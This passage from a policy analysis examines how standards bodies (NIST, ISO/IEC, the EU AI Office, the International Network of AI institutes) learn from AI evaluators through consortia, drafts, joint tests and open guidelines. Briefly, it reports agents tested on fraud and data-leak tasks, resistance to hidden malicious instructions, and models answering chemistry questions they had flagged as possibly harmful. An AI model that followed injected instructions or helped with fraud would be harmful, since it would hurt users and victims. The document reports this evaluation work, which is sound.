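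The members first met in person in December 2024, ten months after the launch. By then there were more than 290 of them. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, they presented several pieces of work:

- Findings on a voluntary template for reporting how an organisation manages the risks in NIST's Generative AI Profile, a guide to the risks of systems that produce text, images and other content.
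- Lessons on how to evaluate whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, covering capability assessment, threat modelling and evaluation methods.
- An assessment of the difficulties in preventing deliberate misuse of models that companies offer as online services.

All of this could help people who write evaluation guidelines. NIST evidently saw some value in the chemistry and biology work, since it restarted that group in 2026. But NIST has publicly described each item in only a sentence, so outsiders cannot tell what members found or whether any guideline changed as a result.

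NIST had promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May 2026 that the agency had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. This criticism is slightly too harsh, because NIST had published the general goals and a summary of the December meeting. The consortium may also have helped NIST's authors in private, but evaluators outside it had almost nothing to learn from or correct.

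The consortium then showed little public sign of activity for well over a year. NIST had expected to take new applications in 2025, and in July of that year the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told it to convene the consortium. But in March 2026 NIST still listed a "re-envisioned" consortium among its future plans, and it did not call for new members until 29 May. It expected activities to resume "in earnest" in August 2026, 20 months after the members' first in-person meeting.

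Claude Mythos Preview appeared during that gap, as did the first results showing that models could complete the UK's cyber ranges. Evaluators who had missed the deadline for AI 800-2 had no active consortium to turn to either, as far as the public record shows. NIST still ran open calls in the same period. One of them, a request for information about the security of AI agents, drew about 400 submissions, more than the consortium had members. Unlike a comment period, a standing group needs staff and political support continuously.

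It is hard to tell what the consortium has done since August. By 20 October, NIST had changed "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" in much of its application page and was still inviting organisations to join. NIST gives the complete list of activities only to members, and their contract limits what they can say publicly about the consortium. As of early December, NIST does not appear to have published a record of a meeting or any document by the new task groups. After four months, it is too early to call the groups a failure, but they have not yet provided evidence that the new arrangement works better.

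### Zero drafts: outside input before the formal committee

NIST has made more visible progress with zero drafts, the preliminary standards that it writes with outside input and hands to a formal committee. It launched the pilot project in March 2025 in response to complaints that AI standards took too long to write and that their authors needed advice from many kinds of experts who rarely took part. These problems are hard to solve together because a larger committee usually takes longer to agree. NIST hopes to collect the extra views beforehand so that the committee has less to settle.

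NIST first proposes several topics and asks which are most urgent, what each document should cover, and what existing work it should draw on. In the pilot, it proposed four topics and chose two: documentation of AI models and datasets, and testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) of AI systems. The two it did not choose were a map of AI terms and system designs, and technical measures for reducing the risks of synthetic content.

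For each chosen topic, NIST publishes a concept paper or outline and asks for reactions. It then writes a full draft and revises it after further rounds of input. When the text is ready, NIST submits it to a standards body as a proposal for a new standard.

Dunietz, who leads the NIST group responsible for AI standards and guidelines, listed several ways for outsiders to contribute in his 2026 slides, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*. They can use email, listening sessions, the AI Standards Coordination Working Group or the NIST AI Consortium. The coordination group brings in the views of other federal agencies, and the consortium has its own task group for the TEVV draft.

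Outside organisations host the listening sessions, where NIST hears people's views in person. These sessions could suit the benchmark developers Li and colleagues interviewed, who had little time even to maintain their own tests. A university could invite ten of them to compare experiences for an afternoon instead of each writing a letter. The quality of the advice would depend on whom the host invited.

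NIST asked for replies to the TEVV outline by 12 September 2025 but said it would consider later ones for subsequent versions. An evaluator who learned something in October could therefore still send it to NIST, but wouldn't know when NIST would use it.

### What the TEVV draft will cover

NIST's *Outline* (2025) proposes to begin with definitions, because evaluators use some basic terms inconsistently. It defines evaluation broadly, as using a clear and documented method to determine whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. Testing is evaluation by a strictly specified procedure that others can repeat. Verification is an evaluation of whether a system meets its specification, and validation is an evaluation of whether it meets the needs of its intended use.

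For example, a hospital might buy software to transcribe doctors' notes under a contract that requires 98% of words to be correct. Software that meets this requirement passes verification, but it may still fail validation if most of its errors are in the names of drugs, since doctors could not safely use it. Someone who knew only the specification would miss the problem.

The rest of the draft would help organisations turn their aims into requirements and choose suitable methods. It would also explain the limits of testing AI systems. NIST warned that many results are probabilistic, and that an evaluation can become outdated as a system or its surroundings change. One appendix would give practical examples and another would summarise current methods.

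NIST decided against detailed recommendations on those methods because the field was changing too fast. That is sensible for a document that may take years to become a standard, but it leaves out much of the advice that evaluators most need to keep up to date, such as how to stop an agent from looking up answers or when to stop using a benchmark. A new finding about either would probably belong in the appendix on methods, if NIST included it at all.

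Zero drafts let evaluators contribute early but do not give them a lasting channel for feedback, because NIST's control ends once it submits the draft. The text will go to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in ISO/IEC's SC 42. INCITS/AI may propose it as a new project, and SC 42 may then accept it. After that, NIST does not expect to maintain the document and will have no more influence than a typical contributor to a national body.

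### Whether zero drafts have saved time

The pilot took 16 months to produce its first full draft. A year after the launch, both documents were still outlines. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), an initial public draft on documentation for models and datasets, came out in July. NIST accepted input until 16 September and said the next version might be the last.

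The TEVV document was still an outline on 30 July 2026, and NIST does not seem to have published a full draft since. By early December, almost 15 months had passed since the deadline for replies to the outline. A long government shutdown in autumn 2025 probably slowed the work somewhat, and NIST was also trying out a new process, but neither seems enough to explain the whole delay.

Zero drafts save time overall only if they shorten the committee's work by more time than NIST spends on them. If NIST submitted the documentation draft at the end of December 2026, it would have spent about 22 months on it. SC 42 would then have to finish in 14 months, instead of the usual 36 or so, for the standard to appear as early as if someone had proposed it directly in March 2025. ISO's shortest regular timetable is 18 months, for a total of 40 months.

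This comparison is somewhat unfair to NIST. Perhaps nobody was ready to propose such a standard in March 2025, and people who go straight to a committee also spend time preparing a proposal. Evaluators can use a public zero draft while they wait for the final standard. Later zero drafts may take less time now that NIST has some practice.

Still, there is no evidence yet that the process is faster. Neither document appears to have reached a formal committee, so nobody can know how much work either would save there. Dunietz said only that NIST was "excited to see whether" the process could make standards development faster and broader.

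The case for broader input is more promising. More than 1,700 people registered for a NIST webinar on AI standards in March 2026, far more than could work in a committee. Registering is much easier than helping to write a standard, but some of these people are more likely to contribute if they can send an email or talk for an afternoon than if they have to attend three years of meetings.

### Liaison seats on ISO/IEC committees

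Once a draft reaches SC 42, an outside organisation can follow it through a liaison seat. ISO and IEC offer three kinds, none of which carries a vote. A category A liaison takes part in the work of a whole committee or subcommittee. It receives the documents, attends meetings and can nominate experts to working groups. A category B liaison only receives information, while a category C liaison contributes to a particular working group.

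An organisation applies to ISO or IEC to become a liaison, and needs two thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members. The committee reviews its liaisons at least every two years, so a useful partner can stay involved through many drafts.

For an evaluator, one clear advantage of joining a working group over the NIST AI Consortium is that the group's experts are writing the standard. An evaluator who spots a bad definition can propose a better one and hear the objections the same day. Not having a vote matters less at this stage because working groups try to agree by discussion.

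Few evaluators could get such a seat on their own. ISO and IEC look mainly for non-profit organisations with members in many countries, such as industry associations and scientific societies. METR is a non-profit but has no such membership, so it would probably have to send an expert through a national committee. An international association of evaluators would be a better candidate, but it would have to find people willing to attend for years and decide what they should say. A surprising result from one small laboratory could easily fail to reach the standards body this way.

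A liaison seat also does not speed up the committee. An expert may report a new form of cheating during the final vote, when the national bodies are considering a text that the working group finished months earlier. Unless a national body raises it, the finding may have to wait for the next edition.

### The EU's code of practice and the groups that followed

The European Union (EU) found a much faster way to involve many outsiders. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Act requires the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to arrange codes of practice explaining how to fulfil those duties. The resulting code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the law.

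Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, including AI developers, academics, civil society groups, copyright holders and independent experts. The AI Office divided the work among four groups, on transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical measures against those risks, and how companies govern them. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

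Independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the text. They published a first draft after 45 days and two more by the following March, with meetings and written comments on each draft. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, just over nine months after the opening meeting and ten weeks after the deadline in the Act. NIST took 16 months to produce the first full draft of a shorter and less contentious document.

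The EU's process was faster partly because the participants did not have to agree. The chairs decided what to accept, whereas an ISO committee would have had to resolve the main objections. The chairs also had a legal deadline. The faster schedule gave participants only two weeks to comment on the first draft, compared with 60 days for AI 800-2. A small group like the fair housing coalition would have struggled to run a trial in that time.

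The chapter on safety and security calls for developers of the most capable models to use "state-of-the-art" evaluations. An appendix covers how to carry them out, but the chapter has no fixed list of benchmarks. This is useful because when a test becomes saturated, a developer may have to replace it even though the code stays the same. Somebody still has to decide which methods count as state of the art, and that requires regular contact with evaluators.

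The drafting groups had finished their job once the code was complete. The EU's arrangements for continuing advice consist of three other bodies, two of which the AI Act itself provides for:

| Body | Members | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Signatory Taskforce | Companies that signed the code, with the AI Office as chair | Discuss how to apply the code and how AI is developing |
| Scientific panel | Up to 60 independent experts | Advise the AI Office, warn it about systemic risks and help develop evaluation methods |
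| Advisory forum | Industry, start-ups, civil society and academia, with permanent seats for bodies including CEN and CENELEC | Give technical advice to the Commission and to the board of EU member states |

Independent evaluators fit best on the scientific panel. The panel's tasks under the Act include contributing to tools and methods for evaluating general-purpose models, including benchmarks. But its members must be independent of AI developers, so someone who tests models for Google or OpenAI cannot join. Those companies can share their experience through the taskforce instead.

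This separates people who had worked on the same drafts. If an AI company thinks a test exaggerates a danger and an independent evaluator disagrees, each may tell the AI Office without hearing the other's argument. Commenters on AI 800-2 had the same problem. The AI Office could solve it by holding joint meetings. The advisory forum brings industry and academia together, but it covers the whole AI Act rather than the details of model testing.

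None of the three bodies can change the code by itself. The Act directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate a review when appropriate, particularly as new standards emerge. The Commission has indicated it will review the code at least every two years, so the first review would come by summer 2027. If revisions also come every two years, *R*/2 alone will add 12 months to the average age of the evidence behind the text, however often the scientific panel meets.

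## The case for learning from joint tests and shared testbeds

Standing groups and comment periods both collect opinions of a text, but a guideline can seem clear to every reader and still leave out a setting that changes the result. Evaluators may notice the omission only when several teams follow the guideline on the same test and get different scores. On this view, the best feedback on a guideline comes from using it, so standards bodies should take part in joint tests or build testbeds where they can try out their own advice.

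### How a disagreement exposes a gap

Suppose a guideline tells evaluators to let a model reason step by step, mark its final answers and report a standard error, but sets no rule on the length of replies. Two laboratories give one model the same 1,000 maths questions. Laboratory A cuts off each reply after 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), while laboratory B allows 4,000. The model needs more than 500 tokens for 80 of the questions, and would get 72 of those right if allowed to finish. Laboratory B reports 90.0%. Laboratory A marks the 80 unfinished replies as wrong and reports 82.8%.

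Each score has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a gap of 7.2 points is unlikely to be due to chance. When the laboratories compare replies, they find that many of A's stop in mid-sentence. The standards body now knows that the guideline should also tell evaluators to report the length limit and how many replies it cut off. Without the comparison, neither laboratory would have had reason to write to the standards body, because both had followed the guideline and got a plausible score.

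Joint tests can also show that a rule is unnecessary. If raising the token limit from 4,000 to 8,000 did not change the results, the standards body could let evaluators choose the limit.

The method works only if the teams make different choices. If one team in five would pick the short limit, and teams choose independently, the chance that both limits appear among *n* teams is 1 − 0.8ⁿ − 0.2ⁿ. That is 32% for two teams, 48% for three and 89% for ten.

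### The International Network's exercises

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has run three such exercises. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it in December 2025, when the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

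The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes a real case much like the invented one. For the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Llama-3.1 405B, in October and November 2024. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their scores differed by more than five percentage points.

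The institutes shared their code and logs and read the model's replies together. They traced the gap to the token limits and to how their software picked out the final answer from each reply. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American score of 96.4% and the British score of 94.8%. More than 60% of the mistakes Singapore first counted against the model therefore came from the test set-up.

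The institutes knew that GSM8K was probably saturated, but this did no harm. Saturation can even make a benchmark a good check on evaluators, because when a model gets nearly everything right, a team that reports a much lower score has probably done something different.

The institutes also got different scores on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, though none of them had made a mistake. On a scale that combines precision and recall, the American team reported 82.7%, Singapore 77.5% and the UK 73.3%. The Americans had asked the model to reason and had spent more time improving their prompt. The right amount of effort depends on the purpose of the test, so a guideline cannot prescribe one correct prompt. The institutes found it more informative to report the range of scores across approaches. They also discussed registering their methods in advance.

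In the Network's next exercise, members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The organisers of the following exercise applied its lessons by using two AI judges instead of one and keeping the judges' verdicts off the main marking sheet, so that they would not influence human markers.

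That exercise tested AI agents and was the Network's largest. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. In the first, led by Singapore, two models worked as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information. The AI judges disagreed with human markers on between 15% and 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. In one case the judges rated it harmless for an agent to move money out of stolen accounts.

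The humans also disagreed with one another. Some tasks raised debatable questions, such as whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before testing begins. The French team found a flaw in the instructions for the AI judges, which asked them to work out what kind of task they were marking even though the testers already knew. The Canadian team found that agents resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English. It suspected that the agents were simply worse at following instructions in Farsi, in which case a higher pass rate would not mean they were safer.

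The UK led the other strand, on cybersecurity. British, EU and Australian teams ran two open models on 119 hacking tasks and changed one setting at a time. Rewording the prompt or removing a tool made no significant difference. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped, and running more than five attempts at each task made the results little more certain. A higher temperature, which makes replies more random, hurt one model but not the other, although the report's analysis and summary are inconsistent about which.

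These negative results could spare evaluators some pointless rules, but they may not hold for more capable models. Both models tested were fairly weak, and Seah and colleagues warn that a tight token limit could make a stronger model look worse than it is. They suggest testing settings on a few tasks first, setting the limit beyond the point where extra tokens help, and checking that agents can complete every task. The agents ran into faults in the test's virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed.

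### From the exercises to the Network's guidance

After holding workshops in San Diego in late 2025, the Network's members published eight areas of agreement and five open questions in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The UK promised more detailed guidance, which the members completed in July 2026 as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). They say they developed it from their own work and built on AI 800-2, but the main text does not link its advice to particular exercises.

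Some of the advice fits what the pilot found. Evaluators should always score models the same way, which would have removed at least part of the gap on GSM8K. They may vary the prompts when they want each model's best performance, as the American team did on SQuAD2.0. The glossary also calls registering methods in advance best practice.

The Network advises evaluators to explore prompts and settings with two to five questions, tune them on 70% to 80% of the total, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. Otherwise evaluators may fit their prompts to the same questions they use for the reported score. Scoring fewer questions makes the result less precise. On a 600-question test with a score of 67%, using only the 120 to 180 held-back questions raises the standard error from 1.9 percentage points to between 3.5 and 4.3. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and a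 joint test would be a good way to find out whether they suit small benchmarks.

Evaluators should also check AI judges' marks against human marks on a sample, keep full logs and read transcripts. They should compare early results with the developer's published scores, because the company hosting a model may be running a degraded version.

The Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice, what evaluators with little money should do first, and how to measure whether a model has recognised a test when its output does not mention it. Members have addressed some open questions in separate papers. According to the AI Security Institute, France's institute advises evaluators to start from the decision a test will inform and to try lightweight tests first.

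The guidance does not cover how to build new tests or interpret results. It also does not treat agent evaluations as a separate subject, although many of its practices apply to them. The Network had presented its agent exercise by July 2025, when the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) appeared. A year later, the guidance still did not include the suggestions on token limits and faulty test environments, though the Network planned to cover agents next. The pilot took about two months, but the members did not complete their guidance for another 20. Joint tests can produce findings quickly, but that does little to shorten *L*, the delay before publication, if the members take this long to write them up.

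NIST could use the Network's guidance when it finishes AI 800-2. The United States is not among the listed participants in the language or agent exercises, although the British-led strand used hacking tests that CAISI had adapted. NIST may therefore have to learn from those exercises by reading about them.

### NIST's testbed, workshops and chemistry benchmark

NIST can also learn from practice through its own testbed, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which it launched in July 2026 and which uses private data. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), organisations with data propose tasks, developers submit models, and NIST scores every model the same way. NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually. In the three tests in its *AITE Overview*, models interpret images of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), human genome variants and public safety events.

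The first results, in NIST's *AITE Test Results*, covered one unnamed example model. Its average error rate on the genome test was 56%, slightly worse than random guessing. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that performance on so few tasks may not carry over to others.

Data owners get measurements of how leading models perform on their own task, developers see how their models compare, and the public gets a leaderboard and a summary report at least once a year. NIST has not described how any of this would inform its guidelines. AITE is also unlikely to expose ambiguous instructions, because one organisation runs every test. It could still show whether NIST's advice is practical. If the staff followed AI 800-2 on hundreds of tests, they would soon learn which practices took too much time, and could tell the authors.

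NIST's workshops on monitoring AI systems after release had a more direct link to guideline writers. CAISI held three in April and May 2025, including a large one with the consortium, one of its few visible activities that year. About 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies attended. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines attendees' views with a review of 87 papers and sorts the material into six kinds of monitoring, such as checking that a system still works as intended or that it is secure against attack.

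Practitioners at CAISI's workshops reported that organisations shared too little information about incidents, and repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring methods, including field studies. CAISI was in a position to act on these requests because it also wrote guidelines. NIST's August draft on real-world testing, AI 200-2, covers some of the same topics, but there is no public evidence that the workshops prompted it. The workshop report took about ten months to appear, and by then four of its eight authors had left NIST. They may have taken with them details that the report omits.

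DualChem, Scale's chemistry benchmark, came from a February 2025 research agreement. According to FedScoop, the government chose the subject, experts compiled the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Scale found that models often identified that a question could have harmful uses and answered it anyway. Whether they answered did not depend on how they had rated the question's risks and benefits.

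An accuracy score would not show that behaviour, so a future guideline could recommend that evaluators record a model's rating of the risk alongside its answer. The centre helped to build DualChem and wrote AI 800-2, so its staff may already be passing on such lessons, but it does not seem to have a published route for doing so. Fenkell, Scale's policy head, told FedScoop that the benchmark is a tool for assessing AI risk and that the partnership could serve as a "blueprint" for building more tests.

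### The proposal to learn from EU sandboxes

The EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under a national authority's supervision. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) want standards bodies to learn from these sandboxes. A company that applies a standard to a real system may find that a clause gives too little guidance, or that a test method gives different results each time.

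The draft European standard on quality management lets companies set up internal processes for reporting concerns, but gives them no channel to the committee responsible for it. Nannini and colleagues argue that evidence of the standard's failures therefore builds up in company files and sandbox reports "without a structured pathway into the standards revision cycle".

They propose a common reporting form on which participants would assess both their own compliance and the standards they used. Sandbox authorities would have formal links with the European committee JTC 21 and the relevant ISO/IEC working groups, so that findings could reach drafters during a revision. Researchers would also compare sandboxes in different countries. As with two laboratories that get different scores, two authorities that interpret the same requirement differently may be working from an unclear text.

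Other researchers describe how the lessons could spread. *MARLA* (2026), a framework for regulatory learning under the Act, allows national authorities' findings to feed into harmonised standards. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) cites draft Commission rules that encourage authorities to share sandbox results with outsiders, and argues that others could reuse each project's final report. But a committee does not have to respond to a report it receives. Nannini and colleagues are probably right that no formal route exists, though sandbox findings may still reach standards informally.

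### Cost, participation and secrecy

Joint tests can be expensive. Seah and colleagues list 70 contributors to the agent exercise, in which teams translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 software tools and then marked the results by hand. A centre with a budget of $10 million could not afford this for every draft. In the much smaller pilot, three teams met weekly for about two months and used public benchmarks, yet they found the clearest example of an unstated setting changing a score. A standards body that mainly wants to check its wording could run a similar pilot before publishing a guideline.

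A bigger problem is that few teams take part. Under the earlier assumptions, three teams have only a 48% chance of exposing a choice that one evaluator in five would make. The real chance may be lower because the Network's teams are all government bodies and often use the same software. In the fraud and leaks strand, Singapore ran the main tests for everyone, so the other teams could disagree about marking but had little chance to find problems in running them. A hospital or a small testing company might make different choices. AITE is open to both in principle, but NIST is accepting very few new tests and models in its first phase.

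Sandboxes may also struggle to attract companies. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that following a harmonised standard offers a direct route to compliance, which joining a sandbox does not. Companies may therefore lose interest in sandboxes once the standards are published, just when the committees need evidence of how well those standards work.

Some tests are too sensitive to share. The Canadian institute supports openness about methods but would withhold dangerous chemical, biological or hacking material. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments. In principle, such a system could produce a trustworthy score without showing the questions to the developer or the model to the evaluator.

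It would be less useful for explaining why two scores differ. The three institutes solved their GSM8K problem by reading one another's code and the model's replies, which secrecy could prevent. They could instead practise on harmless questions. If two laboratories' software extracts answers differently in school maths, it will probably do so in chemistry too, and a standards body can publish the correction without revealing any sensitive questions.

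## The case for guidelines that evaluators maintain themselves

Evaluators who find such a correction could also publish it themselves. Supporters of this approach want evaluators to write working guidance in the open and revise it as they learn more. Standards bodies would later adopt the parts that had worked in practice. NIST left detailed advice on methods out of its zero draft on testing, so somebody else has to keep that advice up to date.

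### How an open guideline changes

Software developers have long written standards in public repositories, websites that store every version of a text and show who changed what. Anyone who wants a change edits a copy and submits it as a "pull request", which other people can read and discuss line by line. Named maintainers accept it, reject it or ask for revisions, and they periodically release a numbered version of the standard.

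Suppose the two laboratories whose maths scores differed because of a token limit were using such a guideline. Laboratory A could propose the missing sentence about the limit and attach both sets of results. Another evaluator might object that some hosting companies cut replies short without telling anyone, and suggest an exception. If a maintainer accepted the revised sentence after two weeks, everyone could read it that day.

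People who need a stable text could wait for the next numbered version. If the maintainers released one every six months and stopped accepting changes two weeks before each release, *L* would be 0.5 months and *R* six months. The newest evidence would be 3.5 months old on average, compared with 21 months in the earlier illustration.

SPDX, a data format that volunteers maintain under the Linux Foundation, already works much like this. Its repository keeps the latest release separate from the next version, which a public website shows, updated after every accepted edit. The repository also keeps corrections to older versions separate, so users can get a fix without adopting new features. The release notes list each accepted change with a number and the contributor's name. Contributors can therefore look up what happened to their suggestions, which NIST did not promise to people who commented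 on AI 800-2.

### How volunteers extended SPDX to AI

Companies use SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) to write a "software bill of materials", a machine-readable list of a program's components and their licences. Until recently it had no good way to describe an AI model or the data behind it. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025), in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, describe how a working group added one. Several of them belonged to the group, so they are partly judging their own work.

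The group formed in 2021 and held one-hour online meetings that anyone could join. It found its first members through personal contacts and opened a public mailing list in June 2022. By May 2024, 92 people had attended at least one of its 82 meetings, but only 20 had attended more than six.

Members considered 103 possible fields, such as a model's limitations or a dataset's collection method. They kept a field only if it served the group's aims, they had a way to represent it, and they agreed it was necessary. They ended up with 36 and made only five of the AI fields and six of the dataset fields compulsory. In earlier drafts, the group had tried to record every detail, but practitioners objected that most organisations don't keep such thorough records. The group also settled on one field for known biases instead of a list of every possible kind.

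In May 2023 the group began publishing release candidates, which are nearly final versions, and asked for changes. Over the next year it received 20 proposals on the AI and dataset sections and accepted 16. SPDX 3.0 came out on 16 April 2024. Rajbahadur and colleagues also trace three design changes to people outside the group:

| Source of the feedback | Problem | Change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenChain, a project on licence compliance | Auditors need to know which standards a model or dataset already meets | A new field for compliance with standards |
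| A question at a conference panel in Vancouver | Free-text entries on energy use and performance are hard to search | Structured entries |
| Discussions at a conference in Japan | Tracking the origins of AI models and data separately would put people off | A single field covering both |

All three changes began in conversation rather than in the repository. NIST's request for information on AI agent security drew about 20 times as many submissions as the group's open call for changes. Putting a draft online didn't bring in many outsiders, so the group's members had to go to conferences and ask for criticism.

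The group also had some evidence that the format was useful. Before the release, researchers asked ten outside practitioners what they would want to know about an AI system, without showing them the proposed fields. The format could record everything they mentioned except configuration and deployment, which the group had postponed. A large software company later found that the format covered every item on its internal ethics and legal checklists, but only 60% of the fields in its model cards, which are short descriptions of a model. The format also covered 13 of the 14 kinds of information that companies must register under parts of the EU's AI Act, all except who had taken part in testing.

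SPDX 3.0 was released about three years after the group formed, which is no faster than the two to three years that Rajbahadur and colleagues give as the usual time for an ISO/IEC standard. The main advantage was that companies could try the draft from May 2023 and use the finished version as soon as it came out, without waiting for a formal committee.

### What happens at formal adoption

An approved organisation can submit an existing specification to ISO and IEC as a "publicly available specification" (PAS), and the national bodies vote on it without first drafting a text of their own. According to a history from OMG, a computing standards consortium, volunteers published SPDX 1.0 in August 2011 and four further versions by 2016. ISO and IEC first published SPDX as an international standard in 2021.

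SPDX 3.0 is now taking the same route. ISO (2026) told voters in the draft it sent them that a PAS submission need not follow all of ISO's usual format rules. People outside the committees could still comment until 8 June, according to *ISO/IEC DIS 5962* (2026), a notice from DIN, the German standards body. By June, ISO listed the vote as closed and the standard as still under development.

If ISO publishes the standard at the end of December 2026, *L* will be about 32 months for someone who uses only the ISO edition, counting from when the volunteers released the same specification. The illustration used nine months. The SPDX technical team is already working on version 3.1. Rajbahadur and colleagues say the format urgently needs new fields for AI agents, prompts and later changes to a model, so ISO is likely to publish a text that its own authors already consider incomplete.

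This delay matters more for a company whose regulator or customer accepts only the formal standard than for people who can use the volunteers' latest version.

Testing guidelines would also be harder to maintain than SPDX. Software can check whether an SPDX file contains the required fields, but it can't reliably check whether an evaluator has chosen a valid benchmark, so maintainers would have to settle more disagreements by judgement.

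### Evaluators' own reporting formats and guidelines

Evaluators began several projects of this kind in 2025 and 2026. One is Every Eval Ever, a shared format for recording how someone ran a test, with a community repository of results. The format has fields for the prompt template, the temperature and the token limit. The token limit was one of the settings behind the gap between the Network's GSM8K scores. Converters import results from three widely used testing tools, so evaluators do not have to enter everything by hand.

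In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined these records with information about benchmarks and models. They based their list of what evaluators should report on a review of 52 papers, and also interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff. Readers can use the cards to trace a claim such as "99.4% on MATH" to the exact set of questions and scoring rule. The cards cover 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

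Reports omitted at least one setting needed to repeat the test for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. When developers and outsiders had both reported on the same test, the developers gave none of these settings and the outsiders gave 16.6% of them. Only one party had tested the model for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. In about half of the groups where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold.

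The first figure is somewhat harsh, since a result with one missing setting counts the same as a result with none recorded. Still, a standards body could learn things from these records that it wouldn't learn from comment letters. After publishing a final AI 800-2, NIST could check whether more evaluators had started reporting their token limits. If few had, it could ask whether the advice was unclear or too much work to follow.

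*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives guidance on study design, which reporting formats do not. It covers trials that randomly give some people access to an AI system and compare their performance with that of a control group. It sets out 33 guidelines and offers them as a "blueprint for standard setting". Some of the guidelines address problems particular to AI, such as a company updating its model halfway through a trial or control group members secretly using a chatbot.

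The paper also calls for a stricter statistical threshold for new causal claims, a *p*-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. By the standard formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting an effect would then need about 70% more participants, or roughly 340 instead of 200. Small groups may not be able to afford this. If the guideline were open, they could propose an exception for pilot studies and show what the larger sample would cost.

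One of the paper's models is the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) Guidelines, which encourage researchers to register their plans and share their data and code. The Center for Open Science published them in 2015 and a new edition in 2025. With a revision interval of ten years, *R*/2 alone is five years, so outsiders don't necessarily revise their guidelines quickly. Slow revision may not matter much for advice to share data, but it would matter for advice on how to stop participants from using a newly released model. The trial guidelines appeared as a workshop paper, and somebody will have to maintain them if they are to keep up with AI. They could also be submitted to CAISSI, whose draft on measuring uplift is open for comment until February.

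*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more continuous process for research on the inner workings of neural networks. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of the same behaviour. A third study found that each was partly right, but that their different methods made the results impossible to compare.

They propose a public platform for evidence that rarely appears in papers, such as failed replications, partial results and criticisms. Researchers would discuss this evidence and turn the practices that worked into guidelines that others could keep editing, like Wikipedia articles. Professional auditors might eventually use the guidelines. The platform would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim relied on. If an experiment later failed to replicate, maintainers could quickly find any advice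 based on it.

Such a platform might help the benchmark developers who told Li and colleagues that they rarely heard from users. But it is only a proposal, and it would need many active contributors. Lan and colleagues also warn against treating guidelines as definitive checklists, because a poor study can still pass one. They don't want anyone to rely on the audit system until researchers have tested and refined it.

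### Standards from evaluators' associations

Independent evaluators have begun to organise. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* is an invitation to the launch of a network of independent evaluation groups, where the organisers planned to release "a new standard for independent evaluations". The speakers included a former acting director of NIST's AI centre and people from METR, RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio. AVERI, which also had a speaker there, has proposed "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of leading developers, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). No standards body appears to have adopted either proposal yet.

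MLCommons has got further. This non-profit consortium of more than 125 organisations maintains benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware and the safety of AI models. MLCommons says that two parts of the ISO/IEC 42119 series on AI testing cite its benchmarks as examples. It is also contributing to another part, on what makes a benchmark useful, and to guidance on ISO/IEC's standard for AI management systems.

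This is the clearest sign that a standards body will take up evaluators' work, though a modest one. Citing a benchmark as an example does not require anyone to use it, nor does it commit the committee to following later versions. MLCommons also has people working inside the committee, so the committee did not cite its benchmarks on their merits alone.

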